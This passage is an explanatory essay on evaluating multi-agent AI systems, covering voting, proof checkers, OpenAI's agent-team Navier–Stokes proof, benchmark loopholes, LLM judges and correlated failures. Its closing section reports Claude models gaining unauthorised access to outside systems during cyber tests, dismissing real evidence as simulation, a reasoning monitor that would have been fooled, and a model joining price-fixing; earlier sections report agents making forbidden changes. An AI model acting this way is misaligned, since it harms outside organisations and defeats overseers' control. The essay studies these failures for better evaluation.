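Random agents would fail under the same rules. A position usually allows three legal moves, and agents choosing at random would give each the same chance of winning the vote, so the right move would win a third of the time however large k was. The institution's floor is zero, and the model without voting also scores practically zero, so the whole result comes from the interaction between the two. Like an ordinary majority vote, this one only amplifies skill the agents already have.

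A different trivial agent, a few lines of ordinary code that follow the strategy in the prompt, would score 100% without a vote. Meyerson and colleagues accept this, and reply that they wanted to test long execution and were not interested in the solution itself. But this possibility limits their claim of a "multi-agent advantage", by which they mean solving something that a single agent cannot. The single agents in question had to write out every move and could not run code.

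In a smaller test that left more of the work to the model, GPT-4.1 mini agents multiplied large numbers by splitting each problem into two simpler ones. They voted on how to split it and again on how to combine the answers. As the number of votes required grew, their accuracy rose to 100% on five-digit numbers and 95% on six-digit numbers. A single agent did worse on both, but it wasn't given equal compute, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from dividing the work.

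### Mistakes that voters share

The formula assumes independent votes, but earlier studies of majority voting found that models often make the same mistakes. For the puzzle, Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 sampled moves and found no move that it got wrong both times. This is some evidence of independence, but at one error in a thousand, each run would contain only about ten mistakes, too few to rule out a modest tendency to repeat them.

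The full run did show such a tendency. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on only one or two of the million moves. This happened much more often when the software accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding those answers removed some of the shared errors, which seems to be the main benefit of step 3. It did little to lower the average error rate, because very long answers were rare.

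Move 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting, far more than any other. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top. Some agents read one list from the wrong end, so they mistook disk 14 for the top disk, which was disk 2, and moved disk 13 onto that peg. These agents disagreed about how to write the new position, and because the software counted a move and its position as one answer, this split their votes between two candidates. The right answer kept gaining when the researchers drew more votes afterwards, but a vote on the move alone would have been closer.

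If the model had chosen the wrong answer more often than the right one, a larger k would have made the right answer less likely to win. When each vote is right 40% of the time, the right answer wins 23% of the time at k = 3 and 2% at k = 10. Just one such move among a million would probably ruin the run.

Software that checks moves against the puzzle's rules could have settled move 10,241 immediately, because putting disk 13 on top of disk 2 is illegal. The result of such a check doesn't depend on how many agents agree.

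### What a perfect checker can do

Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one. The group then needs only one right attempt, however rare right attempts are. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent,

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success per attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
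|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 99.996% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | 99.995% |
| 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a proof checker and 10,000 attempts, an agent that fails 999 times in 1,000 is almost certain to succeed, even though it would look useless working alone. Voting would not help it unless its wrong answers hardly ever coincided.

The bottom row shows the limit on what a checker can contribute. A checker can recognise a right answer but can't produce one, so how far random agents get depends on the size of the search. A four-digit lock checks every guess perfectly, and a program that tries all 10,000 codes will always open it, so the success comes entirely from the lock's rules. A program typing random symbols would almost never produce a long mathematical proof, even with every computer in the world, so the floor for that task is effectively zero.

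Independence matters here too. Suppose an agent succeeds 0.2% of the time on half of a set of problems and never on the other half. Its average success rate is still 0.1%, but after 10,000 attempts at each problem it will have solved about half of them, and more attempts won't solve the rest.

Mathematics has a nearly perfect checker in Lean, a language in which people or models write proofs in enough detail for software to verify every step. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems produced computer-checked proofs of famous open problems. These proofs are correct, but it is harder to establish how much of the success came from the model and how much from the number of agents and the way they worked together.

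### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra proved that it can. When a smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest, the fluid's speed can grow without limit in a finite time while its energy stays finite.

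A group of about 10,000 agents reached the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. They sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or about 270 messages and 13 million tokens per agent. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to formalize the proof in Lean and verify it. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison's estimate in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) is consistent with this. He used public rates for GPT-6 Astra to price the 300 billion tokens that OpenAI used on all the problems it tried at $15 million. At the same rates, the tokens for Navier–Stokes alone would cost $6.5 million.

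It would be a mistake to read this as 10,000 attempts with one success. The agents in a group could message each other, and OpenAI describes several ways in which its staff directed them:

- Staff gave separate groups different versions of the problem, some asking for a proof that flows stay smooth and others for a proof that they can break down.
- Nearly 100 agents working on a related question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, solved it in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution.
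- Staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof received this help.
- When training produced a better version of the model, staff switched the agents to it partway through.

The checker probably contributed less to finding the proof than the retry formula might suggest. In OpenAI's account, the agents arrived at their solution first and the Lean version followed. Lean therefore established that the proof was right, but the agents must have decided which ideas to pursue some other way. They could have used their own judgement, criticism from other agents, calculations they ran or ideas that staff passed on.

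Part of the result may also be due to influences outside the system. OpenAI began the effort after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. The rumours turned out to be about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had solved a related problem using Claude and Codex heavily. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw this work before its release, and that the proofs differ significantly. It also says it thinks it unlikely, but can't rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Changing the number of agents would not reveal such an effect, because the effect would be in the base model.

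### Four thousand problems, mostly one prompt each

A month later, OpenAI released 722 papers in 372 groups after giving an internal model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). These results look much more like the work of single agents, because most came from one agent's response to one prompt (Dent, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, 2026).

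Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) break the release down further in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42% of the results. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs, and 14 others needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in frontier mathematics. Only 21% of the results are counterexamples, which are often easier to find by trial and error than general proofs.

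The results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation each. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this amounts to 1 to 20 million tokens and costs $100 to $1,000, and conclude that OpenAI can't have used teams of 10,000 agents again.

| Result | Agents | Time or computation | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler | Nearly 100 | About 50 hours | Not published |
| Navier–Stokes | About 10,000 | 88 hours | 130 billion |
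| Typical October result | Usually 1 | About 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro | 1–20 million (estimate) |

One agent's share of the Navier–Stokes tokens, 13 million, is within the range for a typical October result. The October release therefore shows roughly what one agent can do with one team member's token budget, though on different problems. Because a single agent with one prompt has no teammates to vote with or learn from, the release is strong evidence that the model accounts for much of AI's progress in mathematics.

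### Success per problem and success per attempt

The model made progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9%, and fully solved about 234, or 6%. If it had only one attempt at each problem, these percentages are also its average success rates per attempt, far above the 0.1% in the earlier example, and the checker did little more than confirm the results.

But a result can come from one prompt and one agent even if OpenAI sent the same prompt to many agents and kept the best response. If the model had ten independent attempts at every problem and all the problems were equally hard, a 9% success rate per problem would mean about 1% per attempt. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) complains that OpenAI disclosed neither the procedure nor the failure rate, and asks whether the model wrote each proof in one attempt or revised it in response to Lean. The figure of 4,000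 gives a failure rate of about 91% per problem, but the rest of the complaint holds. OpenAI published prompts for only ten of the results.

An average also does not show how success is spread across problems. A rate of 6% could mean that the model would solve the same 234 problems every time and never the others, or that it has a 6% chance on every problem. More attempts and a good checker would be worth much only in the second case. Rerunning the unsolved problems with the same prompt would distinguish the two. In the first case, a rerun would solve almost none of them. In the second, one rerun would solve about 226, and ten would solve nearly half.

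The success rate behind some earlier results is unknown. In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten mathematical advances by Astra and acknowledged that the model had failed on other major problems, but didn't say how many (eWeek, *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*). Alpöge said that Claude Fable, a public model, reproduced about half of the ten within 24 hours, using a generic prompt and no internet access. This is close to a test that replaces one model with another, and it suggests that the reproduced results didn't depend on anything unique to OpenAI's system. It can't show that Fable is half as good as Astra, because Astra had already solved all ten problems. A fair comparison would also include problems on which Astra failed.

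### A team against the same number of loners

To find out what the Navier–Stokes team added, an evaluator would have to run the same model without a team but with a similar number of tokens. The team had 130 billion, about 10,000 times as many as one agent would have with three hours of computation. A single agent working at the same speed as a team member would need 880,000 hours, or about 100 years, to use that many, so a team at least saves time.

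The practical test is to compare 10,000 agents that can exchange messages with 10,000 that cannot. Both groups would have the same model, tokens, tools and starting information, and Lean would check every proof they submit. If the silent agents also solved the problem, the team's success would be due more to the model and the number of attempts than to cooperation. If they failed, communication would have contributed something, unless the team had been lucky. Help from staff would need a separate comparison, since staff could also show the Euler solution to silent agents.

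One problem can't settle this, because each group either solves it or doesn't. Repeating the experiment at full size would cost millions of dollars each time, but the Euler problem took only about 100 agents. An evaluator could run 100 communicating agents and 100 silent ones on several dozen problems of similar difficulty and compare how many each group solved. The problems would have to be new to the model, so none could have public solutions.

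### Evolutionary search and plain repetition

Researchers have made this kind of comparison in *evolutionary program search*, an institution that takes fewer resources to run and in which later attempts build on earlier ones. A model writes several programs, and an automatic evaluator scores them. The software returns the best ones to the model to improve, and the cycle repeats. In plain repeated sampling, every attempt starts from the same prompt, and the software keeps the best one.

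Evolution can, in theory, need far fewer attempts than plain sampling. Suppose a good program needs three improvements, and each attempt has an independent 10% chance of finding each one. A fresh attempt finds all three 0.1% of the time, so plain sampling needs 1,000 attempts on average. If the software keeps each improvement and looks for the next, it needs about ten attempts for each, or 30 in total.

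The calculation depends on the evaluator giving partial credit to a program that has only one or two of the improvements. A checker that only accepts or rejects finished answers rejects all partly improved programs alike, so evolution cannot select the better ones. Evolution can also get stuck if the best early program can't be developed into a solution, whereas plain sampling starts over each time.

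Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) compares its full system, which evolves programs from earlier attempts, with a version that always starts from the same initial program. The full system did better with the same compute on two mathematical problems, finding faster ways to multiply matrices and packing spheres around a central one. This is direct evidence that building on earlier attempts can help, though DeepMind tested only these two kinds of problem, and both suited its system.

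*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compared evolutionary systems with two simple methods, one of which was plain repeated sampling, on improving mathematical bounds, designing agent scaffolds and entering machine learning competitions. The simple methods matched or beat the evolutionary systems in all three areas. For the mathematical bounds, results depended most on how experts had framed the search and what knowledge they had put in the prompt, much as the strategy in the prompt mattered in the Towers of Hanoi.

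The two findings are compatible, because evolution may help on some problems and add little on others. But the second is a reason not to credit evolution with everything an evolutionary system discovers. Unless someone has run the same model the same number of times without evolution, a discovery may be due to the model, the evaluator and the person who set up the problem.

Noisy evaluation caused a further problem when evolutionary search was used to design scaffolds. The test sets were small and scores varied a lot between runs, so the search often selected a scaffold that had scored well by chance, and simple hand-designed majority voting did best. For example, if 50 scaffolds would all score 60% in the long run and each takes a test of 100 questions, the best of them will score about 71% by chance. That is about 11 points higher than it would score on new questions.

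## Agent failures that a good group result hides

A group can score well while its members perform badly. Markets whose traders act at random can be almost efficient while prices swing wildly, and AI agents doing science can reach right answers while ignoring evidence they have gathered. A company that always runs the same system may care only about its result. But if someone later removes a checker, gives the agents new tools or uses them elsewhere, previously harmless mistakes can do damage.

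### Passing by doing nothing

τ-bench, a benchmark from the company Sierra, includes tests of customer-service agents for an airline and an online shop. The agent talks to a customer played by a language model, is supposed to follow a written policy, and can change a database of bookings or orders. The grader compares the final database with the one that the correct actions would have produced, and in some tasks also looks for certain information in the agent's replies. Some customers ask for things that the policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, which leaves the database as it was.

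An agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent returning only empty responses passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o scored lower on the airline tasks, at 35%. The empty agent's score depends entirely on how many customers ask for something forbidden, so if only 10% did, it would score about 10%.

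Several stronger models also appeared to do worse than an agent that does nothing. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which describes the public leaderboard HAL, at least seven of 14 entries scored below 38% on the airline tasks, including GPT-5 at 30%. But Yangze Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found that the grader ran only when a conversation formally ended, and HAL's general-purpose scaffold often stopped without triggering that ending. So the grader ran on only 51% of this scaffold's conversations, and the leaderboard counted the rest as failures.

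Liu graded the missing conversations by the benchmark's own rule. Over nine models and 41 of the 50 tasks, this raised the scaffold's accuracy from 30% to 43% and closed a 13-point gap to a scaffold written for this benchmark. Most of the gain came from tasks that an agent passes by leaving the database unchanged. On tasks that require a change, accuracy rose from 28% to 33%. The 38% floor is therefore not comparable with the published scores. To get a comparable floor, an evaluator has to run the empty agent in the same scaffold with the same grader.

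Silence could also raise a score by keeping conversations out of the average. Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026), in *J-tau*, a Japanese version of the benchmark, found that τ-bench treated persistent empty replies and badly formatted tool requests as technical faults and excluded those conversations. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, ended half of its airline conversations with empty replies and still scored 93.3%, the highest of the 11 models compared. Its score fell to 28.7% when the researchers counted such conversations as failures, while the scores of the strongest models changed by only a few points.

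Repairs to τ-bench have dealt more with faulty tasks than with the rule that rewards inaction. *SABER* (2025) corrected annotation errors and clarified policies in the airline and retail tasks. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* adopted many fixes from outside audits, and *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that 29 of the 50 airline tasks changed. But according to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), the version released in March 2026 still grades airline tasks by the final state of the database and whether the agent gave the required information. An agent that does nothing can presumably still pass many of the tasks that call for a refusal. In retail, a language model now also checks statements about the conversation, but only 40 of the 114 tasks include such statements.

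Running a trivial agent before publishing a benchmark would expose the problem. *MultiVerse* (2026) tested an agent that gives a fixed, uninformative reply and then stops, and the agent passed none of 397 tasks. *CogArena* (2026), which puts agents through behavioural experiments, used a script that presses random valid keys, then tightened, replaced or dropped several measures that the script had passed too easily.

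To test refusals, an evaluator could also pair each forbidden request with a nearly identical one that the policy allows, and give credit only if the agent handles both correctly. An agent that always refuses, or never replies, would then score zero.

### Scaffolds that do the agent's work

In ComtradeBench, an agent collects trade records from a simulated data service that sometimes fails or returns duplicates, then submits a clean set. The language models Claude and Kimi both averaged 97.5 on its leaderboard, while a script without a language model scored 96.8.

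*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) traces the near-tie to two causes. The scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates, fetched every page and submitted the result, which left the model almost nothing to decide. The scorer checked the format of the submission and the agent's report about it, but not whether the records were right. Invented records scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as correct ones, and an empty file with a tidy report scored 0.648.

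Fixing only the scorer left all the models tied, because the scaffold did the work correctly for each of them. Fixing only the scaffold gave the models real decisions to make, but the old scorer graded the results badly. When the researchers fixed both, eight models scored from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 down to zero for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-7B. The zeros may exaggerate how poor those two models' judgement is, because the new scaffold also required them to write out every record themselves, a mechanical job that weak models can fail.

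A scaffold that handles every fault is good for someone who only wants clean trade data, whichever model is inside. Its help becomes a problem when that user gives the model a different job and expects it to handle faults it has never had to handle. A scorer that accepts invented records is a problem even for a user who only wants the trade data, because it could lead them to buy a system that doesn't work.

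Averages can hide failures as well. In the repaired test, GPT-4o ranked fifth by average score, but its worst run scored zero, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 never scored below 0.787. Reporting the worst run along with the average would show buyers this difference.

### Broken rules in a smooth conversation

A real customer-service system has no answer key, so companies often have a language model read the transcript and judge whether the agent did well. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared such judges with other methods on 2,160 conversations from τ²-bench, a later version of the same benchmark. Two people labelled 120 of the conversations.

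In 11 of the 120 conversations, the agent made a change that the policy did not allow, such as cancelling a booking it should have left alone. These conversations were often polite. A judge running on GPT-4.1 mini passed 10 or all 11, depending on how much of the transcript it saw, and giving it the policy made no real difference. Without the policy, the strongest judge passed six. With the policy, it failed all 11, but it also failed most of the conversations the agent handled correctly.

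A simple rule that uses no model caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether the agent made one. This is weak evidence for the rule, because Im counted a case among the 11 only if the agent had made a change that the task didn't call for. Humans labeled 53 conversations in total as cases where the agent wrongly made or withheld a change. The rule caught 24 of them, the GPT-4.1 mini judges caught six to nine, and comparing the final database with the answer key caught 40.

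Even comparing the final database with the answer key does not reveal violations that leave no trace there. Im cites research on the airline tasks in which 8% to 17% of the calls that changed data broke the policy although the final database was correct. An agent might, for example, make the right change without first confirming the customer's identity. This does no harm until someone impersonates a customer, so a company that looks only at results would not notice the problem before then. To find such cases, an evaluator has to check the order of the agent's actions against the conditions in the policy.

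Forbidden changes occurred in 11.1% of conversations when no second model checked each change before it took effect, and adding that check didn't significantly reduce them. In the conversations that Im traced, the checker rejected valid requests because the summary it received left out facts such as the order's status and the customer's authentication. Evaluators therefore need to test a safeguard separately, counting both the bad changes it stops and the good ones it blocks.

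### Programs that fail together

Engineers have long used redundancy to protect against software faults. Several teams write a program from the same specification without consulting each other, and the system takes a majority vote among the outputs. If the programs fail independently, two will rarely fail on the same input.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers accepted each version only after it passed 200 tests, then ran all 27 on a million random inputs. Individually, the versions were very reliable, and six never failed. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more versions failed together. Independent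 failures at the same rates would have produced only about 126 such inputs.

The counts also show how much a vote would have helped. Suppose an engineer picks three of the 27 versions at random and takes a majority vote, which fails whenever at least two of the three are wrong.

| System | Failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| One version, on average | About 700 |
| Vote among three, if failures were independent | About 1 |
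| Vote among three, with the actual overlaps | About 37 |

Voting would cut failures by about 95%, but the system would still fail more than 30 times as often as it would if the versions failed independently. An engineer who tested only the voting system would see the large drop and might well conclude that the failures were independent. The experiment used one small program written by students, so the exact ratio may not carry over to other software, but it shows that working separately is not enough to make people's errors independent.

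A rate of 37 failures in a million would be acceptable for many uses, but it depends on how often difficult inputs come up. On two of the million inputs, eight versions failed at once, and a vote among three randomly chosen versions would fail on such an input about 20% of the time. If difficult inputs became common, the system would become much less reliable even though the versions and the voting method hadn't changed. Evaluators could detect this risk in advance by counting how often versions fail together, and on which inputs. The same check is useful for language models, whose errors also overlap.

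### Finding the agent to blame

When a group does fail, it can be hard to find out why. Qi and colleagues explain that one invented fact or misdirected message can spread through later rounds until the original mistake is hard to recognise, and that without a diagnosis developers don't know what to improve.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built a test set for this problem from the logs of 127 multi-agent systems that had failed at their tasks. Human annotators marked the agent responsible and the decisive step, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Language models then read the logs and tried to identify both. The best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for identifying the step was right only 14.2% of the time.

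West, Weng and colleagues (2025) did better in *Abduct, Act, Predict* by having the model propose a correction and predict whether the task would then have succeeded. This raised accuracy in finding the step that caused the failure from 16.7% to 47.5% on logs from automatically designed teams, and from 12.1% to 29.3% on logs from a more complex system designed by hand.

The definition of the decisive step is also partly a convention. Suppose a planner makes a mistake and a reviewer who should have caught it approves the plan. Correcting either error would have made the task succeed, but the definition attributes the failure to the planner because that mistake came first. The test set also contains only failed tasks, so it can't show whether these methods would find mistakes that other agents made up for. Rerunning successful tasks with one agent's safeguard removed would reveal some of those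 mistakes.

Identifying which agent caused a failure also requires an accurate record of who did what. In HAL's airline data, Liu found that 68% of 2,334 records listed the grader's actions as the agent's own. To work out the correct final database, the grader carried out the correct actions in the same environment as the agent, and the software added them to the same list. In 58 records the agent had done nothing, but the list showed the complete correct sequence. HAL's maintainers confirmed the error and published a warning, but did not change the records. Labelling every action with the program that performed it would have prevented the error.

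Sometimes no agent is at fault. Yano and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol sort failed conversations by cause. In their retail tasks, it attributed 23 of 63 failures to the agent, which ran on the open model GLM-5.2, 36 to the simulated customer and four to the evaluation software. In a version that relied on machine translation, it attributed 54 of 86 failures to the software. These are one model's judgements, but they suggest that an evaluator should rule out the customer and the software before replacing an agent.

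### Testing members alone and groups whole

Even an accurate test of every member may not predict what the group will do. In *MAEBE*, Erisken, Gothard and colleagues (2025) asked six small or inexpensive models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, to rate their agreement with 90 moral statements from 1 to 7. Some statements were about helping everyone equally, and others about accepting some harm for a greater good.

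Each model answered every statement 12 times alone. It also answered in groups of six, either six copies of one model or one copy of each model. The agents in a group took turns in a shared chat for four rounds, and the researchers averaged their final answers. The prompt for a model working alone also described it as a member of a group, so that only the discussion differed.

For most models, the groups' answers differed from those the model gave alone. They often moved towards the ends of the scale, apparently because agents reinforced each other's views. Averages can conceal this. If three agents answer 2 and three answer 6, their average is a neutral 4. If discussion then persuades everyone to answer 6, a group whose average was neutral has taken a strong position.

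A supervisor meant to bring the agents to a consensus didn't reliably steer them towards its own usual way of reasoning. Agents often gave peer pressure as a reason for changing their answers, according to a language model that classified their explanations. However, the researchers chose a prompt that made most groups converge within four rounds, so the experiment can't show how strong the pressure would be under other instructions.

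A company that always uses the whole group could test only the group. But if it later replaces a member or has an agent work alone, the group's past answers would be a poor guide to how the new group or the lone agent would perform. Recording each agent's answers when it works alone, in the first round of discussion, and in the last round would show how much discussion changes the answers and which agents influence which others.

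### Answers and actions

The moral statements in MAEBE have another weakness, because a model can agree with a statement without acting on it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that safety questionnaires depend on the assumptions that a model's answers carry over to its behaviour inside a scaffold, and that its behaviour carries over from one real situation to another.

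They doubt the first assumption because the two settings differ in four ways:

- **Inputs:** A questionnaire describes a situation in a few sentences. An agent has to find the relevant facts among emails, chats and files.
- **Outputs:** A questionnaire usually offers a short list of answers. An agent can take many actions that no one has listed.
- **Interaction:** A model usually answers a question once, while an agent sees the results of what it does and continues.
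- **Internal processing:** A scaffold can structure the model's reasoning and planning over a long task.

In one of their examples, a questionnaire tells a model that its company will replace it tomorrow and asks whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent at work would get the same news in a cheerful email about a new release, surrounded by lunch plans and a fire safety policy. It would have to realise the email was about itself, and nobody would ask whether it planned to do anything.

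These differences are good reasons to doubt that a model's answers predict its actions, but they don't prove that answers never do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their case preliminary and the question an open empirical one. An evaluator could study it by giving the same model matched pairs of tests, each pairing a written question with a realistic task that uses tools, and measuring how often the answer predicts the action. A questionnaire that predicted actions well would be a useful and inexpensive test.

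MAEBE's own results suggest that questionnaires can be unreliable even without a scaffold. Erisken and colleagues reworded each statement to mean the opposite and reversed the answer scale, so a consistent model would have kept the same score. On statements about accepting harm, most models' scores shifted considerably, sometimes from one side of neutral to the other.

### A test that was not closed

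The environment can also hide a failure. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to find a hidden piece of information on a target machine in a fictional scenario. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake gave them access. The incidents involved seven test runs and four models, each working alone.

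The test's rules called for a closed network, which would have kept the same conduct from harming outsiders whether or not the model was careful. A scorer that recorded only whether the model found the information might even have counted its persistence as a success.

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the internet as a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also misread evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. To test this, researchers restarted the models partway through the incidents and edited the evidence they saw. Stronger signs that the systems were real made little difference to Claude Mythos 5's behaviour until the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 became much less likely to continue when the researchers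 added clues that no one had authorised the attack.

Pre-release checks had not revealed the risk of misconduct this severe. Anthropic has since added a test in which a model can complete the task only by going outside the systems it is permitted to use. In a simulated version of the most serious incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so it is unclear what they would do on the real internet.

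In the same assessment, Claude Fable 5 took part in price-fixing in a simulated business, although it had earlier described the practice as unethical. One case can't show how common such mismatches between answers and actions are, but a questionnaire alone would not have revealed this one.

Anthropic deliberately turned off safeguards for these tests, and a company using the models could reasonably reply that it keeps them on. Anthropic found that the filters shipped with Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. But a separate monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it too accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. Rules can also change without anyone deciding to change them. The fourth incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic did not discover until August that the network had been open.
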